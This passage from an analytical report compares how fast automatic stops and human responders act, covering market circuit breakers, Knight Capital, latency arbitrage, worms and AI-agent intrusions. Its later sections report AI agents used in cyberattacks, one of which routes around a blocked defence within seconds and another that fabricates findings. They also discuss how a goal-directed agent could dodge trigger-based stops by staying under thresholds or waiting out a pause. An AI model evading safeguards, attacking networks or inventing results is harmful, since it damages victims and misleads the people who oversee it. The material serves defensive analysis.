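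Automatic responses act without delay, but only in the cases their designers anticipated. The stock market also had a market-wide halt, but it did not go off because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and the Dow fell 9.2%, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), by the stock exchange IEX. IEX reports a consensus that it would have been better if the halt had gone off.

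### The later halts, and whether traders race to beat them

Later in May 2010, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a pause in trading for individual shares. The permanent version, limit up/limit down, began in 2013. It prevents trades outside a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, normally 5% either side for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

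Regulators also changed the market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker, to follow the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that the CME has matching limits for its stock-index futures, so the futures can't keep falling while share trading is stopped.

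A weakness of these rules is that investors know the trigger, so those who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck. If enough of them do this, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports the same complaint from critics. It also cites a source at a European exchange who said that halts for single shares had worked well but market-wide halts could increase uncertainty.

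China's experience is the best-known case for the magnet effect. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt when the main index moved 5% and a closure for the day when it moved 7%. Within four trading days, the market had hit both levels twice and lost more than a tenth of its value, and the authorities suspended the rule. After the first halt, the index needed to fall only two more percentage points before investors would be unable to sell until the next day, so it made sense to sell at once. In the US, the first two levels are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second doesn't close the market for the day.

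The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, which gave researchers some evidence on whether traders rush to sell before a halt. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' own trade association, finds that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. It also finds that selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper on average afterwards. The association has an interest in defending halts, but the findings are based on detailed trade and quote data.

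*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results for the same four halts. Prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. This fits the idea that a pause helps buyers return. However, the halts lasted 15 minutes, which is long enough for people to read the news and change their minds, so they are weaker evidence about a five-second pause.

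The halts didn't reverse the falls. The S&P 500 closed below the 7% trigger on two of the days, down 7.6% and 9.5%. The magnet effect looks possible but not inevitable, and it probably depends largely on how much traders lose by being late. The E-mini pause of 2010 gave them little reason to rush to trade before it, because it lasted only five seconds and its trigger depended partly on stop orders that other traders couldn't see.

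### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Customers' orders went through a program called SMARS, which split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The trouble started with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in SMARS. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete, but this didn't matter as long as nobody turned it on.

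In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg.

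The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS began processing pre-market orders. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

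After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders with Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each one, however many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a short position of about $3.15 billion in other stocks.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions passed in less than a second if they grew at a steady rate. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources,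 staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The mistake was understandable because the new code was the most recent change. But Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders with the flag set it off there too.

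In Boyd's terms, the team's orientation was wrong, so acting sooner would only have spread the fault sooner.

### How Knight spent the time

The SEC doesn't time each stage of Knight's response, but its findings allow a rough division.

| Stage | What happened | Likely share of the 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Senior staff saw unusual positions at the opening, though not how serious they were | The first few minutes |
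| Investigation | Technology staff looked for the source and tried repairs on the live system | Most of the time |
| Decision | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Mixed with the investigation |
| Containment | Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes | Probably short, since Knight controlled the servers |

This division excludes the emails because they arrived before the first unwanted trade. They gave Knight an extra 89 minutes to respond, about twice as long as the failure lasted. If someone had read and understood them, the response time could have been zero. The SEC concludes that Knight could have prevented the whole event by connecting the messages to its monitoring or by having a second person check the installation.

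Once trading started, detection was no longer the main problem. The problem was that Knight treated investigation as something it had to finish before it could decide. The final loss works out at about $10 million for every minute of unwanted trading. At that average rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes, with the cause still unknown, would have limited the loss to about $50 million. (The true figure could be quite different, because the rate varied and most of the loss depended on what Knight later got for the shares.)

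Disconnecting SMARS would have disrupted customers who were relying on it on the first day of a new scheme, and the system accounted for at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. The monitoring screen was also showing inaccurate numbers, so the people in charge may not have known how much they were losing. These conditions make their hesitation easier to understand, but they are also the reason to decide in advance when to disconnect. Under pressure and with bad information, people tend to look for a repair that lets them avoid the more disruptive choice.

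Knight knew how to build automatic stops. Some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down when their losses exceeded a limit. In October 2011, another part of the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market. Knight then changed that system to stop quoting after it made a trade, but didn't consider whether its other systems needed a similar control.

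A simple check in SMARS could have compared the shares in each parent order with the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. A limit on the firm's total exposure could also have blocked new orders. US rules already required such controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under its market access rule.

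### Stopping without a diagnosis

In 2010, the Chicago exchange's computers handled detection, decision and containment without anyone first investigating the cause. The staff report explaining the crash came out almost five months later. Knight's staff had far more time to respond, with 89 minutes before the first bad trade and 45 minutes after it, but they misread the fault and had no rule requiring them to stop anyway.

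A five-second pause would not necessarily have saved Knight. A pause can end a panic because buyers come back and the conditions that fed the panic are gone when trading resumes, but Power Peg would have carried on as before. Knight needed a stop that stayed in place until someone had found the fault, and that kind of stop does much more harm when triggered by mistake.

The exchanges' halts would have been a poor substitute for Knight's own controls, because the halts react to prices, and a program can lose a lot of money without moving prices very far. The SEC reports that only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10%. Knight's systems had all the information needed to detect that 212 customer orders couldn't justify millions of trades. An automatic stop works best where it can measure the fault directly instead of relying on a symptom such as a sudden price change.

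Neither accident involved an opponent trying to avoid being stopped. In 2010, thousands of traders followed their own rules, and none of them needed the crash to continue. In 2012, Knight's Power Peg code had no goal and couldn't learn. It didn't hide its trades, move to another server or send fewer orders when people started looking for it.

Some of the trading in the 2010 market was deliberately manipulative. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from west London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to market manipulation, and the US authorities said that the large sell orders he placed without intending to trade had contributed to the imbalance that day. But he was trying to profit from price changes, not to get past the CME's pause.

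An AI agent with a goal could try to get around the trigger. If a bank blocks transfers above $10,000, an agent stealing money could send $9,900 at a time, or use several accounts. If a halt lasts five seconds, the agent could wait. The magnet effect is a mild form of the same problem, since investors change their behaviour because of a halt but aren't trying to defeat it.

Automatic stops can still help against such an agent, particularly if it doesn't know the trigger or can't do its work without setting it off. For example, a cap on total transfers is harder to avoid than a cap on the size of each transfer. But the Flash Crash is weak evidence of how well such stops would work, because the trading programs involved never tried to get around the pause.

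## The speed race between trading firms

Trading firms try to beat each other, unlike the programs in the Flash Crash, which weren't trying to get past anyone's defences. For about two decades, some firms have spent heavily on reacting faster than their rivals, and the rivals have sped up in response. Researchers can time the results to the microsecond (a millionth of a second), so this is one of the best-measured cases of competing on speed against opponents who adapt.

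The firms compete over latency arbitrage. Latency is the time information takes to travel between computers, plus the time the computers take to react. When a price moves in one market, quotes in other markets are briefly out of date, and the first firm to trade on an outdated quote takes the profit.

### One trade in microseconds

The loser is usually a market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker on Exchange B offers to sell 1,000 shares at $50.01. A large order then pushes the price on Exchange A up, so that buyers there will pay $50.04. Until the market maker changes its offer, anyone can buy the 1,000 shares for $50.01 each and sell them on Exchange A for $50.04, a profit of $30 before fees.

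The news takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a US appeals court ruling (Rosenbaum, 2026). Say it takes 200 microseconds to reach Exchange B, where all the firms keep their computers. Firm 1 then needs 10 microseconds to react, Firm 2 needs 15 and the market maker needs 40. The table shows when each message arrives, in microseconds after the price change.

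| Change | Firm 1's order | Firm 2's order | Market maker's cancellation | Who gets the $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 215 | 240 | Firm 1 |
| Firm 2 cuts its reaction time to 8 | 210 | 208 | 240 | Firm 2 |
| All three halve their reaction times | 205 | 207.5 | 220 | Firm 1 |

Firm 2 gains the whole $30 by saving seven microseconds. If new equipment halves every firm's reaction time, the outcome stays the same, because only the order of arrival matters.

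Matching the fastest firms' speed wouldn't protect the market maker either. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if four firms try to buy at the same instant that the market maker tries to cancel, the cancellation comes first only about one time in five. The market maker loses $30 the rest of the time, for an average loss of $24 per race. If this happens once for every hundred ordinary trades, it has to earn an extra 24 cents on each of those trades to cover the loss. It does so by widening its spread, so investors who aren't in the race help pay for it.

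### Shorter gaps, same profit

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied one such trade, between the E-mini future in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. The two prices should move together, but whenever one jumped first, a firm could briefly buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from about 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to about 7, while the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

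Competition between trading firms shortened the time available to exploit each price gap but did not reduce the profit from it, whereas in most businesses competition reduces the profit on each sale. The profit probably held steady because the size of a gap depends on how far the first price jumps before anyone can react. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react would have been in time for most gaps in 2005 but too late for most in 2011.

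### Finding the losers in London

That single trade was worth about $75 million a year, but one trade is little guide to the market as a whole. Ordinary market data can't show how common such races are, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other, including the replies telling a trader that an order or a cancellation had failed. The UK's financial regulator obtained about 2.2 billion of these messages, covering trading in the shares of 350 large and medium-sized companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

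The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went after the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader couldn't have been reacting to the first. To set the maximum gap, they added the time the exchange took to process the first message (typically about 150 microseconds) to the fastest observed reaction by any trader to an exchange update (29 microseconds), and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

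The study found that shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had an average of 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in an average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22% of its trading happened in that time. In about 4% of races, the firm whose message reached the exchange first lost because small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

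The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. The total is still large because there are so many races. Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of trading outside races, while the average trader paid a spread of just over 3 basis points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. This is a model's prediction, since nobody had tested it by ending the races.

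Aquilina and colleagues also estimate that latency arbitrage in shares is worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. This is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data from one exchange. Rosenbaum's ruling opens by stating without qualification that investors lose more than $5 billion a year, which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

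### Who keeps up

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses in the London races. Each was fast enough to have a chance in any race but still lost often, because the other five were about as fast.

Traders outside the top six had fallen behind and stayed behind. They made only about 20% of the trades that won races, but had posted about 58% of the quotes that the winners took. So only the few rivals who can afford to catch up do so, and the rest have to find another way to limit their losses.

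Market makers that can't win the race offer worse prices or smaller amounts, so that each outdated quote costs them less. Rosenbaum summarises comments on the US options market in which one market maker said it spent at least $10 million a year just to reduce these losses. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. These firms wanted the regulator to approve a delay that would protect them, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but their behaviour is what we would expect from the London data.

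### How much carries over to longer tasks

Conditions in latency arbitrage are close to ideal for the faster firm. Each firm has done all its investigation and planning beforehand, so when the price moves, its program only has to send one order. The firm whose order arrives first gets all the profit, and a lead of a few microseconds is usually enough.

A small lead helps much less when the work takes an unpredictable amount of time. Suppose two engineers are looking for the same fault, and each search takes from one to five hours, depending on luck. If one works 10% faster, she finishes first only about 57% of the time. If she works ten times faster, she always finishes first, because her slowest search takes half an hour and the other engineer needs at least an hour. An AI agent may well have a lead that large over people, if it can do the investigation at all.

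The winner-takes-all part carries over whenever the damage is permanent, as with stolen customer records.

The London races are least informative about contests in which an opponent adapts partway through. A race ends before anyone can change their approach, and firms adapt between races by buying better equipment over months or years. During an intrusion that lasts several hours, defenders have time to change passwords or disconnect machines, so the intruder may have to make a new plan.

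### Batch auctions

Market makers can also ask for rules that let them lose less money when they are slower. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, rather than handle them one at a time. An order that arrived earlier within the interval would have no advantage.

In the earlier example, the market maker would often have time to cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, Firm 1 and Firm 2 would bid against each other for shares that either could resell at $50.04. Each would rather pay almost that much than lose the shares to the other, so the price would rise until most of the $30 went to the market maker.

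One objection is that a head start still helps when the price changes just before an interval ends. The faster firm's order gets into the current auction, while the slower firm's has to wait for the next one. *Libra* (2019), which proposes a different way to match orders, calculates how often this happens. If an interval has length L, one firm is d behind the other, and prices change at random moments, the chance that both orders reach the same auction is

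(L − d) / L

If a coin toss then decides who gets the trade, the slower firm wins half that often. With a two-millisecond interval and a one-millisecond disadvantage, it wins 25% of the time. *Libra* concludes that batch auctions need long delays to make up for small differences in speed.

But a millisecond is a huge difference between the fastest firms. With the 10-microsecond margins common in London, the same formula gives the slower firm a 49.75% chance. The coin toss also leaves out bidding on price, the main purpose of the auction. The objection is stronger for traders who are many milliseconds behind, as most are.

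Waiting can also be risky. A tenth of a second makes little difference to a pension fund, but a firm that buys in one market to offset a sale in another is at risk until both trades go through. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) reviews the research and concludes that neither continuous trading nor periodic auctions are best on every measure or for every group of traders.

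Exchanges have mostly kept continuous trading. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that some exchanges in Europe, including Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse's Xetra, run periodic auctions alongside their continuous markets. These auctions grew after the European Union capped "dark" trading, in which traders don't display their orders publicly. Many traders may just have needed a new place to trade, so the growth is weak evidence that they wanted to escape the speed race.

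### The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The information IEX receives about prices on other exchanges doesn't go through the coil, so its software can check for signs that a price is about to change and move or cancel a protected quote while the orders aimed at it are still in the cable. If that information were delayed equally, the coil would achieve nothing, because orders would still arrive in the same sequence.

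If Exchange B worked this way, it would learn of the price change after 200 microseconds, and Firm 1's order would arrive after 560. The exchange would have 360 microseconds to correct the market maker's offer, and the market maker wouldn't need to be faster. The delay works only if the exchange controls every route in, since a firm that could go around the coil would win every race.

Data from IEX's own share trading suggest that fast firms were targeting these moments. According to Rosenbaum, 24% of trading on IEX took place in the 0.007% of the day (less than two seconds) when its software detected an unstable price.

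The delay also had to be short for legal reasons. US rules require other trading venues to honour an exchange's best price only if traders can access it immediately. The law firm Katten explains that the SEC's staff considered a deliberate delay of up to a millisecond negligible, because orders already take that long to travel between venues. A batch auction every tenth of a second would delay some orders up to a hundred times longer, so the same argument probably wouldn't apply.

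Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS, another exchange operator, opposed IEX's application, which the SEC approved in 2016 (Fortune, 2016). The New York Stock Exchange called IEX's delay inconsistent with the rules and later proposed a 350-microsecond delay for a sister exchange, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*.

The main opponent since then has been Citadel Securities, a market maker and high-frequency trader that handles about 30% of US trading in share options. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. When a share's price changes, a market maker may have to update its quotes for hundreds or thousands of options, and other traders can take the outdated quotes until it does. Citadel sued when the SEC let IEX extend its system to options in 2025. Bloomberg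 Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Citadel's lawyer told the court the rule discriminated in favour of "one sophisticated set of market participants".

Citadel complained in part that an exchange that cancels quotes harms investors. This has some merit, because a price is less useful if it can disappear when someone tries to trade on it. IEX said its protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, although for some options it could reach 0.2%, or about 47 seconds. Citadel replied that ordinary investors might also trade most in those moments. Rosenbaum thought this was possible but noted that Citadel had offered no evidence.

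The court rejected Citadel's challenge in May 2026. It had to decide only whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence the agency had, so the ruling doesn't establish that the delay makes options cheaper to trade. IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October 2026, too recently to tell whether the delay has that effect.

IEX has had ten years to attract share trading. By the third quarter of 2026, it handled just over 4% of all US share trading and about 8.5% of the share trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the organisation that processes US options trades. This shows that an exchange can impose a deliberate delay and stay in business, but most trading still happens elsewhere.

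Exchanges have reasons to keep the race going. In a talk summarised by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, Budish argues that they make their money from selling data and fast connections, and little from trading fees. An exchange that ended latency arbitrage would make those products less valuable and lose the trading that the races generate, which in London was more than a fifth of the total.

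## Computer intrusions from the Slammer worm to AI agents

A computer worm can finish spreading before anyone has time to change their approach, just as a race between trading firms can end before anyone can adjust. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. The standard example of a fast worm is Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the computer scientist David Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer reached most of the internet's vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

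The AI agents that broke into networks in 2025 and 2026 were much slower than Slammer, taking from a few minutes to several hours, but they could try something else when a defence stopped them. In the cases where response times are public, defenders took so many hours that a much slower intruder might also have succeeded.

### Slammer's doubling time

Starting from one infected machine, the number of infected machines after t seconds is

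N = 2^(t/8.5)

By this calculation, the worm would have infected 133 machines after one minute, about 17,800 after two, and 75,000 after 2 minutes and 18 seconds. The real outbreak took longer because the worm's traffic clogged the networks and because more and more copies reached machines that were already infected.

At Slammer's early growth rate, a one-minute delay makes the outbreak 133 times larger. Defenders would have had to stop the worm within about 80 seconds to keep it below 1% of the 75,000 machines it eventually infected.

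In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated Code Red, a 2001 worm slower than Slammer, to find how quickly defenders had to react to keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for a day. Defenders had about 20 minutes if they blocked infected machines one by one, and about two hours if they filtered out the worm's messages. Filtering allowed more time because one filter works against every copy of the worm, while a list of infected machines is immediately out of date. Both methods required most of the internet's large networks to take part. A worm as fast as Slammer leaves too little time for a person to make any decision.

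Slammer was far faster than any human response, but most of the harm it did was temporary. Every copy sent the same short message and had no other way to spread, so network operators could stop the worm by blocking messages of that kind. Restarting a machine removed it, and Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw six months earlier. Slammer disrupted flights and cash machines, but it didn't steal or delete files.

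### Breakout time and the 1-10-60 rule

The first machine an intruder breaks into on a company's network rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder usually has to move to others. Breakout time is the time from the first entry to the move onto a second machine. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software and investigates intrusions, introduced the measure in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to iXBT's *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*.

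CrowdStrike also promoted the 1-10-60 rule, which calls for defenders to detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and contain the intruder within sixty. Defenders who met all three targets would have taken at most 71 minutes in total, leaving 47 minutes to spare against the average intruder of 2018.

By 2025, the average breakout time among criminal groups had fallen to 29 minutes and the fastest to 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike's *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC*, an article that promotes the company's AI tools. A team that followed the rule exactly would finish investigating 18 minutes before the average intruder moved on, but would have to contain the intruder in those 18 minutes instead of 60. The fastest intruder would move on before the team had even detected the first entry.

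These figures cover criminal intrusions in general, and people ran many of them without an AI agent. CrowdStrike also describes a group that used phone fraud to take over an account and stole data in under five minutes, and it doesn't mention an agent. Criminals can become much faster by preparing. The security company Mandiant found that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* attributes the drop to groups installing their partners' software before the handover, which doesn't require anyone to make decisions faster.

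After moving to a second machine, intruders still need time to do the final harm. In the fastest cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated, intruders took 72 minutes to get from first entry to stealing data, a quarter of the time it took a year earlier. Responders who met the 1-10-60 rule would have stopped them one minute before that.

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, went much further at a conference in September 2026, a few weeks after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident came to light. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports him saying that "there is no breakout time" when an attacker works as fast as an AI model can answer. That is an exaggeration, since an agent still has to take several steps that depend on one another, and the attacks that his company and others have timed take minutes or hours.

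### What agents do when a defence blocks them

Between May and August 2026, CrowdStrike found four groups that had let AI agents choose and run commands during intrusions. One intruder attacked at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and stole medical records from at least one. According to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, he used two agents. The "Supervisor" picked the next step from a plan he had written, and the "Executor" carried it out.

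In one of these intrusions, a defence blocked the agent's first attempt and the agent changed tactics 29 seconds later. After another 17 minutes it had copied five encoded passwords, according to iXBT. Slammer would have kept sending the same message. Blocking this agent delayed it by only 29 seconds, so the block could contain the intrusion only if the defenders had a better defence ready by then.

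The quick change of tactics probably didn't decide the outcome. The agent spent about 35 times as long on the steps that followed. If it had waited ten minutes for a person to think of a new approach, it would have had the passwords after about 27 minutes instead of 17 and a half. Only a very quick security team could have made use of the extra ten minutes.

Companies often describe the speed of these attacks in commands per hour. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically ran up to 40 commands an hour, while a Chinese-linked group that used ARTEX, a system for running hacking agents, could exceed 1,500. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) repeats these figures and adds that requests came as often as every ten seconds. That is at most 360 requests an hour, so the agents must have packed several commands into each request or worked in parallel. Meyers also told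 SiliconANGLE that, in a separate case, an agent had run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes.

Such counts don't measure how much sooner an attack finishes. A better comparison comes from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' investigation team, which described an intrusion in which agents evaluated their results and revised their plans as they went. The intrusion took ten hours. Sam Rubin, who leads the team, estimated that people would have needed a couple of weeks. If that means two 40-hour weeks, the agents needed an eighth of the working time. Counting nights and weekends, they were about 34 times faster. Both ratios depend on Rubin's estimate, though, because nobody ran the same attack with people.

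### The people behind the agents

Most of these attacks had a human operator, whose decisions took time. The clearest account is Anthropic's November 2025 report on a campaign against about thirty organisations, in which attackers misused Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. At the campaign's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. A person made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

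CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* quotes the estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work. If the same shares applied to time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between five and ten times, even if the AI's share took no time. The operators also had to check the AI's claims, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. If an operator took two hours over each of five decisions, the intrusion would last at least ten hours, however fast the AI sent requests.

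Later cases still involved people. The Vanguard USA describes records of the ARTEX campaign's operator giving the agents instructions in Chinese. One of CrowdStrike's four groups, a low-skilled attacker in Indonesia, had to prompt the model by hand to keep it going. Another group started a seven-stage attack with a single command and left most choices to the agent, so the number of human decisions may be falling.

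Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent. The intrusions themselves would have needed far less time, but the company acted during the investigation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, kept looking for the cause while the faulty program ran. Only a few of the roughly thirty intrusions succeeded.

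Some security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, summarises their objections. State-sponsored spies usually try to stay unnoticed, which is hard to reconcile with such a high request rate. Anthropic also left out technical details that would have let others check its findings, and AI companies stand to gain when businesses spend more on defence. The later ARTEX campaign weakens the first objection, because it also involved a suspected state-linked group and very high command rates, but it doesn't resolve the objection about missing details.

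### Attacks that last minutes

In the shortest widely reported case, which Microsoft described on 5 November 2026, an agent needed five minutes to go from its first search to extracting data from a cloud service for storing digital secrets. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that many organisations judge their security teams by how quickly someone answers an alarm. A team with a five-minute target could meet it and start investigating just as the theft ended. The article also stresses that one case cannot show how long such attacks usually take.

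Amazon recorded another attack on a decoy system it had set up to attract and watch attackers. The agent took 94 actions in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, about one every eight seconds, with no syntax errors. The timing is probably accurate because Amazon controlled the system and recorded everything on it. But a decoy is meant to let attackers continue, so nobody was trying to stop the agent during that time.

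A third case has the weakest evidence but includes how long the defenders took to notice the attack. David Kennedy, a security consultant who once worked for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that agents had broken into a customer's network, stolen data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* says nobody has independently verified the account, and the customer remains unnamed.

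If Kennedy is right, the agents' speed made little difference. The company's staff noticed the intrusion only because the encrypted systems eventually failed and restarted. An attack that took two hours instead of 14 minutes would have encrypted the files later, but the systems would probably have failed later too. The company might also have failed to stop one person working by hand.

Vectra AI, another security company, warns against attributing every quick intrusion to an agent. In November 2025, an intruder gained full control of a company's cloud account in under ten minutes. Investigators found signs that the intruder had used language models, but Vectra AI thinks a person directed the intrusion and used the models to write code and explore the network faster.

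### Selected cases and commercial interests

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against fast attacks, and their advertising misstates some of their figures. CrowdStrike reported in 2026 that leads for its investigators triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. A CrowdStrike product page says instead that agents trigger 2.5 times more leads than people do, which does not follow. For example, if human-triggered leads rose from 1,000 to 1,100 (10%) and agent-triggered leads rose from 40 to 50 (25%), the agents' leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast, but people would still trigger 22 times as many.

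The results also depend on how companies find these attacks. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had left their attack files on servers that anyone could open. More careful attackers would be missing from the sample, and they may work more slowly to stay hidden. CrowdStrike also says that agents often reach their goal within an hour, but that doesn't mean the typical attempt succeeds.

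Many attempts fail. On 20 November 2026, Amazon reported a campaign against universities in East Asia in which agents spent a long time on some targets without making progress. A week earlier, it had published records in which agents reported successes against organisations whose systems Amazon couldn't see. Amazon treated those reports as unconfirmed, which is wise because the AI in the GTG-1002 campaign often made up results.

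Success can also mean different things. CrowdStrike told reporters that the ARTEX group had compromised about 140 of its roughly 200 targets in 11 days. The company had only moderate confidence in part of that total, and it confirmed activity beyond the initial break-in at nine organisations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell, provides the best check on the companies' claims. On 24 November 2026, it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had breached systems or knocked services offline. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and ordinary tools, but had become faster and more persistent at low cost.

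The NCSC's report therefore supports the companies on the general trend, but it doesn't show how long an attack takes from start to finish. It does show a change before the attack begins. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Companies that once had a good chance of fixing a mistake before an attacker found it now have less time to do so.

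Repairs have become slower by at least one measure. The median time to fully repair a flaw that attackers were already using rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to figures iXBT cites from the telecommunications company Verizon. Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A researcher working with AI made his first finding within two days of starting, but 71 days passed between the first report and the repair. Four days before the repair came out, one of Amazon's decoys recorded someone trying to use the flaw. In June, the US agency responsible for federal cybersecurity gave government departments three days to repair the most dangerous flaws.

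### How the Dutch institute spent 28 hours

On 21 September 2026, an attacker used an AI agent to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit whose mostly volunteer researchers look for security flaws and warn the people affected. This intrusion is the most useful case for measuring a response because iXBT reports the time taken at each stage. DIVD needed 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more hours to contain the attack.

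| Stage | 1-10-60 rule | DIVD | Share of DIVD's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 1% |
| Investigation (for DIVD, time to first response) | 10 minutes | 19 hours | 67% |
| Containment | 60 minutes | 9 hours | 32% |
| Total | 71 minutes | 28 hours 19 minutes | 100% |

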